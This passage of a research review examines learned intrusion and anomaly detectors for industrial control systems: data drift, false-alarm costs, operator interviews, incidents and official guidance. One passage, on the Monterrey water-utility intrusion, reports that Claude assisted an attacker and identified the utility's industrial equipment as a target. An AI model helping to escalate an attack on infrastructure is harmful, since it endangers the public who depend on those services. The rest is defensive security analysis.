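Even a detector built this way went out of date. AICrit, one of the two, learned from the 2015 SWaT recording that the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an event in 2020, the plant kept that level between 250 and 1,000 mm, and AICrit raised false alarms. It had also learned how the flow responds to the inlet valve, which took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close in 2015. By 2020 the valve had aged and took 12 to 15 seconds, which caused more false alarms. More data from 2015 would not have revealed either change.

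Raman and colleagues draw several practical lessons:

- Software should compare recent data with the training data and start retraining when they differ noticeably. (Shi and colleagues later showed the risk of doing this during an attack.)
- A detector should wait until a deviation has lasted for a set time, so that a brief glitch does not raise an alarm.
- A filter between the plant's database and the detector should discard invalid data.
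- Tests should measure how quickly a detector responds. The running-total method was the fastest they tried, and detected attacks within 9 seconds.

They also recommend designing a detector for one particular plant instead of a generic one. Wolsing wants detectors that work across industries, but the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a generic method such as GeCo can learn a different set of equations for each plant. It is still unclear how much design knowledge an engineer must add, but the experiments with SWaT's diagrams suggest that adding some is worth the effort.

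### Whether simpler models generalise better

Other tests also support simpler models. Wolsing and colleagues ran GeCo on the Tennessee Eastman simulator with its default settings, and it detected all five attacks with no false alarms in 6.7 hours of data. Classical methods also did better than neural networks on Blakely's sodium loop. These results are plausible because a model with few adjustable parameters is less able to memorise the chance features of one recording.

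The evidence is narrower than the number of datasets suggests, though. Three of GeCo's four main datasets come from water systems, and the same research group designed the four rules as well as GeCo and IPAL and ran the competing detectors. Their scores depend on how much effort goes into setting them up. Between the 2022 study and the GeCo study, Seq2SeqNN's detection rate on HAI rose from 4% to 26% and TABOR's on WADI rose from 29% to 57%, probably because the settings differed. The four rules' scores hardly changed, which supports the claim that they need little tuning, but their lead over a well-tuned neural network may be smaller than either study reports.

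GeCo also needed some tuning. Its safety factor was about 1.4 on three of the main datasets but 8.02 on HAI, and a plant without recorded attacks might struggle to choose between those values. In independent tests by Shi and colleagues, GeCo performed best on SWaT but not on WADI.

How well a simple detector performs depends at least as much on the attacks as on the plant. MinMax caught 64% of SWaT's attacks even with its limits widened, which means many of them must have pushed a reading far outside its normal range. On the sodium loop, Blakely's limit alarm caught nothing when the disturbed readings stayed within their limits. Wolsing and colleagues argue that a complex detector that cannot beat such simple rules on a public dataset has not justified its complexity, but they do not claim that simple rules are enough for every attack.

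A simple model can also miss attacks on behaviour that its form cannot represent. The four rules cannot represent a relationship between two sensors. GeCo can, but its equations use only the previous reading of each channel, so they have no term for how long a valve has been open, which Steadytime measures. GeCo sometimes compensates for this. It caught an attack that kept a pump switched off, because its prediction errors accumulated. Its standard sums and products also cannot fully describe the mixing of hot and cold water. After the researchers added a suitable formula, GeCo found the right sensors and coefficients by itself.

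Neural networks can represent far more relationships, but they can learn only those in their training data. The ageing valve at SWaT would have misled a flexible model trained on the 2015 recording as easily as a simple one. If the model is readable, though, an engineer who knows the valve has slowed down can find the relationship that no longer holds and correct it.

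## False classifications in running plants: operators, incidents and guidance

Learned detectors are still uncommon in plants, so engineers rarely have a readable model to correct. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) conducted 18 interviews with people who work on protecting ICS to find out why plants rarely use these detectors (*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*).

### Why plants hold back

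A poster on the same project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), describes the interviewees as engineers, vendors, consultants and others who deal with ICS alarms. The views of the vendors and consultants may differ from those of control room operators.

Practitioners' work with alarms has three stages. Before an incident, they set up the alarm rules. During one, they diagnose the alarm and coordinate the operators' response. Afterwards, they use the stored alarm data to improve the rules. They often struggled with diagnosis and other tasks beyond detection. A detector that only raises more alarms, even correct ones, would add to work they already find hard.

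The interviewees' reasons for holding back included limited data collection, low trust in vendors' technology, and regulation. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects so that staff can see how a model works before relying on it. A pilot on the plant's own network should also expose a high false-positive rate quickly. Hakim and colleagues' models, which flagged about 99% of normal samples on one unfamiliar network, would fail such a pilot within minutes. But staff would learn little about recall from a pilot, because the plant probably won't be attacked while it runs.

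Software that explains alarms could help operators diagnose them. Fung and colleagues generated more than 200 attacks on a simulated chemical plant and tested eight attribution methods for estimating which sensor or actuator the attacker manipulated. A combination of methods did better than any single one. The explanations were less accurate for actuators with only two states, such as a valve that is open or shut. They were also less accurate when detection came early, which is a serious limitation because early alarms give operators the most time to act.

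Legal and technical constraints limit data collection. In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 52 ICS security professionals, 32 in one survey and 20 in another. About 28% of those in the first survey were academics. One respondent explained that staff need the supplier's approval to log on to equipment owned by suppliers such as Siemens or Schneider, or to install security tools on it. Another said that busy network switches drop some of the copied packets that monitoring relies on. A detector trained on the remaining packets would learn from incomplete traffic.

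All 32 respondents in the first survey rated network traffic as highly valuable for finding signs of an intrusion. Only five said the same of data from field devices such as controllers, and 24 said that these data took a lot of effort to collect. But relying on network traffic alone could miss attacks. In Shibbir and Tosh's experiment, Modbus traffic by itself revealed only 22 of 32 attack events.

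### Too few people to answer alarms

For *Practical Barriers in Implementing Intrusion Detection Systems in Control Systems*, Storm and Hagen (2023) interviewed six security experts from Norway's power producers, grid companies and energy-sector emergency response team. The experts considered a lack of staff and time the main barrier. Detection systems took a long time to set up and tune, and were hard to keep correctly configured as the plant's systems changed. Most interviewees had no trouble getting support from top management.

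Storm and Hagen also examined 25 audit reports from 2013 to 2022, 15 of which covered intrusion detection. They list 15 shortcomings. Six concern what happens after an alarm, so a better detector would not fix them. Three of the six are missing procedures for responding to security events, two are a lack of staff to handle events, and one is a missing procedure for alerting the emergency response team.

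Some interviewees had no staff cover at night, and one described a system that relied on volunteers to handle alerts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, staff check its alarms for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and every attack does its damage before the next shift. If attacks begin at random times, staff can respond to only 0.9 × 40 / 168, or 21%, of them. A detector that caught every attack would raise that to 24%, while checking the original detector's alarms around the clock would raise it to 90%.

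The study is more informative about detection in general than about learned detectors. The interviewees counted firewalls, antivirus software and collected logs as detection systems, and nothing they said suggested that a shortage of tested research detectors was holding them back. With so few interviews, the results may not represent the country's roughly 150 companies. Five of the ten companies that Storm and Hagen approached declined, partly because they feared the information would later be used in an audit.

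The interviewees also used detection systems to troubleshoot and to clear unnecessary devices and traffic from their networks, a benefit that the cost formula leaves out. One said that fixing errors alone covered the cost. An alarm that reveals a faulty device counts as a false positive in an attack benchmark, but it may save the plant money.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

The largest interview study on false alarms, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres. The centres belonged to organisations in security, defence and aerospace, and none was in an industrial plant. Only two survey respondents reported using tools based on machine learning.

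The title comes from one analyst, who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives but that staff still had to look at them. The 99% figure is not a measured rate. Survey respondents gave very different figures for their own work. One said that one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

Alahmadi and colleagues found that many of these "false positives" were what one interviewee called benign triggers, which are correct matches on activity that the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java works as intended when it finds one, but a company may need the old version and choose to ignore the alarm. A false alarm, in the stricter sense, is one raised when there is no security event.

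The distinction matters in plants because maintenance, testing and new equipment can cause benign triggers. One analyst described a sudden surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, even though the networking team sat next to them. A detector trained only on normal traffic that flags such a surge has correctly detected a departure from its training data. A more powerful model would probably flag it too, but an analyst who knew about the planned change could dismiss the alarm in seconds.

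Alahmadi and colleagues therefore want researchers and vendors to distinguish the two when they evaluate tools. Tests on recorded data rarely make this distinction. The recordings may also include little maintenance, in which case the measured false-positive rates will be lower than a plant should expect.

Some of the statements that Asiri and colleagues put to 20 ICS professionals closely resembled those in the earlier survey of security practitioners, and the answers were similar.

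| Statement | Security practitioners who agreed, of 20 | ICS professionals who agreed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and first analysis need a human | 18 | 19 |
| I often have to judge whether automated alerts are accurate | 15 | 18 |
| Humans can detect anomalies that automated systems miss | 14 | 12 |

This suggests that people in both settings check alarms in much the same way, but it doesn't show that their tools are equally accurate. Fourteen of the security practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, but the published list of statements for ICS professionals has no equivalent statement. Asiri and colleagues describe false positives as prevalent, but they cite studies of general security operations centres, including the one by Alahmadi and colleagues.

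They also read the last row as showing that 60% of experts consider humans more effective than automated systems. The statement in that row is weaker, because humans could catch a few anomalies that a detector misses even if the detector catches far more overall.

Analysts' impressions are an even poorer guide to missed attacks than to false alarms, because analysts see every false alarm but may never learn of an attack that raised no alarm. Only five of the 20 security practitioners agreed that their tools frequently missed events, and nine were neutral.

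### From a false alarm to a shutdown

Someone has to spend time checking each false alarm. If each check takes 20 minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, a detector with 29 false alarms a day creates nearly ten hours of work a day, more than one person's shift, while a detector with three creates one hour. A check that requires a visit to a remote pumping station would take much longer.

False positives can also lead staff to stop checking alerts. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study at industrial companies, three participants ignored emails about possible anomalies because of false positives. The study covers anomalies in general, not only intrusions, but it is direct evidence from industry for Axelsson's prediction that people stop paying attention to an unreliable alarm.

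Plant staff may feel more pressure than office analysts to keep production running. A respondent to Asiri and colleagues' survey said that people hesitate to report something suspicious if doing so might slow production. Other respondents described staff who had to watch the process and the network at once and could no longer tell real threats from noise. False alarms make both problems worse because each one gives staff more reason to expect the next interruption to be unnecessary.

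The opposite mistake is to act on a false alarm. Asiri and colleagues warn that detection systems designed for offices can misread industrial protocols and cause unnecessary emergency shutdowns, though they give no documented case and offer this only as an illustration. An expert quoted by SecurityWeek described a similar risk on an offshore vessel. Participants in a security assessment agreed that if a monitoring system reported three mooring lines failing, and they could not tell from a quick inspection whether the alarm was true, they would start the emergency procedure, which could end with the crew abandoning the vessel.

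A shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shows how a wrong reading can stop a process that is running normally. According to a Washington Post report from June 2008, an engineer installed a software update in March 2008 on a computer in the plant's business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, and one reactor shut down for 48 hours.

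There was no attack at Hatch, and the safety systems followed fixed logic, so the case is not evidence of how often a learned detector would make such a mistake. It does show how disruptive a mistake can be when a classification leads directly to a shutdown. The automatic shutdown was also reasonable, because a reactor running through a real loss of water would be far more dangerous than one that stopped unnecessarily.

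Learned detectors also have to handle missing data, which occurs in a plant whenever a sensor or network link fails. Moore filled missing features with zeros, as did Hakim and colleagues. In a running plant, treating a gap as a reading of zero may cause a false alarm, while ignoring it may let an attacker who blocks the data go unnoticed. The safest design is probably to report missing data as a separate kind of alarm.

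### From a missed attack to damage

A missed attack gives the intruder more time. The clearest public example is Triton, malware that targeted the safety controllers of a refinery, reportedly in Saudi Arabia, in 2017. The US Justice Department, which announced charges in 2022, says the malware caused a fault, to which the safety systems responded with two emergency shutdowns. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that staff blamed the first shutdown, in June, on a mechanical problem and called in investigators only after the second, in August. The intruders therefore had about two more months when no one at the plant was looking for them.

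The Triton incident didn't test a learned detector either. The safety systems stopped the plant, as they should when a fault occurs, and the mistake came afterwards, in the diagnosis. An extra alarm that reported only "abnormal behaviour" would have added little, because everyone already knew the plant had stopped. Evidence that someone had altered a safety controller might have changed the diagnosis. Interviewees in the study by Fung and colleagues described the same gap between detection and explanation.

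A missed attack can also lead operators to make the wrong decision. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays after attacks on controllers in the United States in 2026. An operator who trusts a false reading may cause harm by following the correct procedure. Process-data detectors that use the same readings could also be wrong, unless other sensors contradict those readings.

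The final stage is physical damage or a loss of service. Help Net Security describes an attack that destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, and had to rework all of it because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. In an earlier attack on Ukraine's power grid, intruders took at least 27 substations offline and cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours, according to *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems* (Nunes, Kayan and colleagues, 2024).

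None of these accounts records whether a learned detector was running, so they cannot show that one would have prevented the damage. They do show that the harm from a missed attack can range from a week's repairs at one company to a power cut across a region.

Public incident reports cannot supply the attack rate that the cost formula also needs. An expert commentary in SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) notes that disruptive incidents are becoming more frequent but remain underreported. The incidents that become public may also be unusually severe, so a plant that based its estimates on them could underestimate how often attacks occur and overestimate the damage from each.

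### Monterrey and the supply of new attacks

Attacks that damage equipment have been rare partly because they require engineering knowledge. Help Net Security bases this conclusion on a review of roughly 40 incidents in the second quarter of 2026 by the security company Kaspersky. Most of the incidents involved ordinary methods such as phishing and ransomware, and only a handful reached industrial machinery. One piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants disabled itself because of a programming error and had no working way to cause the intended damage.

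An intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, suggests that AI could reduce this barrier. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker breached nine Mexican government bodies and used Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. The security company Dragos examined the Monterrey intrusion. The attacker had been looking for data to steal, but Claude identified part of the utility's industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attempt to reach the control systems failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

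The attempt is weak evidence that AI produces new types of attack, since ordinary password security stopped it. It more strongly suggests that AI can turn a data thief into someone who tries to attack a plant. If that becomes common, plants will face more attackers, who may also try a wider variety of attacks.

More attacks a year would make a supervised detector more valuable, but a larger share of novel attacks would lower its recall. Nobody knows that share, and one failed attempt does little to narrow the estimate.

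Most suspicious traffic still does no harm. Help Net Security cites a Cato Networks count of more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025, spread over 14,426 addresses. All the attempts to change data came from one machine. At about 16 read requests per address over the three months, a company with 100 exposed addresses would get about 18 alarms a day if its detector flagged every request. Each alarm would be correct in a narrow sense, but few would deserve an urgent response.

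### Official guidance on alarms and passive monitoring

The most relevant official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in December 2025 with security agencies from the United States and six other countries. This voluntary guidance covers AI in plants generally, including software that predicts when equipment will fail. Companies that sell detection products, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

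CISA describes much the same harm from false alarms as the practitioners do. Alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents, and they distract operators, which can lead to further mistakes. CISA tells plants to learn how many false positives and false negatives to expect and, consistent with Axelsson's argument, to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives.

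The document sets no maximum false-positive rate. In its fictional example, a plant that wants to predict generator failures requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them. A single number would not suit every plant, but "rare" is too vague for a contract. A plant could instead set a weekly limit on false alarms and require the vendor to meet it on the plant's own data.

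CISA also advises plants to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs before choosing a more complex one. That fits the results of Wolsing and colleagues, whose four simple rules often matched or beat neural networks. Plants should test a new system away from production first, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in the plant.

Passive monitoring limits the harm a detector can do, because the detector receives a copy of the traffic or process data and cannot send commands. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. NIST's guide to operational technology security, SP 800-82, tells organisations to make sure that monitoring tools do not impair the control system's performance.

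A false alarm from a passive detector cannot stop a pump unless a person acts on it. The detector also cannot stop an attack, so its value depends on whether somebody sees the alarm in time and knows what to do.

### Automatic or human response

The main argument for automatic response is speed. Raman and colleagues' fastest method detected attacks on SWaT within nine seconds, but that helps little if nobody reads the alarm until morning. The argument is strongest at plants like the Norwegian utilities that had no staff on duty at night.

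Alahmadi and colleagues describe a case from outside industrial control. In 2013, a new detection tool at the retailer Target found malware that intruders were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual, because false alarms have made most security operations centres wary of automated actions that could disrupt business.

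With hindsight, automatic deletion would have been the better choice at Target, but in a plant the response itself can be dangerous. Nunes and colleagues point out that taking an industrial network offline to stop an attack can have serious safety and financial consequences. An operator may reasonably leave an intruder connected for an hour while the process reaches a safe state.

CISA mostly favors human control. It advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can grow before operators notice them. It also says large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in plants. Where AI does change control logic, CISA recommends adding points where a person can intervene, for example when a reading passes a safety threshold.

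Human control also has weaknesses. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how process-plant operators respond to alarms, describes how operators become disengaged when automation takes over routine tasks. When the automation fails, they suddenly have to diagnose the problem and act. Safety alarms have so many possible causes that recovery from them is seldom automated, so operators who may be out of practice have to handle the hardest cases.

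CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It recommends training, including practice at checking an AI system's output against other sensors or the operator's own senses. This would help with an alarm like the one in the mooring-line scenario, if the operator has an independent way to check it.

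A plant can decide separately for each action whether to automate it. Blocking an unknown laptop from the network usually causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a plant could reasonably automate it at a false-positive rate that would be unacceptable for stopping a reactor. Even a small action needs an engineer's approval in advance, though, because the "unknown" laptop might belong to a technician repairing a safety controller.

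CISA also recommends that plants set performance thresholds below which they return to systems without AI. A threshold for false alarms is practical because staff can count them. A threshold for recall is much harder to use, because recall can fall sharply while precision barely changes, as Kus and colleagues found.

### Error rates from working plants

None of these studies or guidance documents gives a measured recall or false-positive rate for a learned detector in a commercial plant. Storm and Hagen report how satisfied their interviewees were, and Alahmadi and colleagues report estimates from office networks. Raman and colleagues measured detection on working equipment, but they did so at SWaT, a research plant whose operators can stage attacks and stop the process at will.

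Secrecy is one likely reason companies publish so little about the attacks their detectors miss. Asiri and colleagues invited ten experts to interviews or focus groups, and all ten declined. They cited company privacy policies, fear of revealing vulnerabilities and possible legal trouble under European data protection law.

Plants could measure false alarms with little risk by running a detector passively and having staff record the cause of each alarm. The trial would need to be long, because even if a detector raised no false alarms in 90 days, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 90 a day, or about 12 a year, at 95% confidence. This assumes that false alarms occur independently at a steady rate. The trial should also include maintenance and a change of product, since 90 days without them would not show how the detector handles them.

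Recall is harder to measure because real attacks are rare and staging them on a running plant is dangerous. Researchers could stage harmless attacks of types that the detector's developers had not seen, either during planned maintenance or on a realistic copy of the plant. Even then, a small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector caught ten out of ten independent attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, because a detector with that rate would catch all ten about one time in 20.
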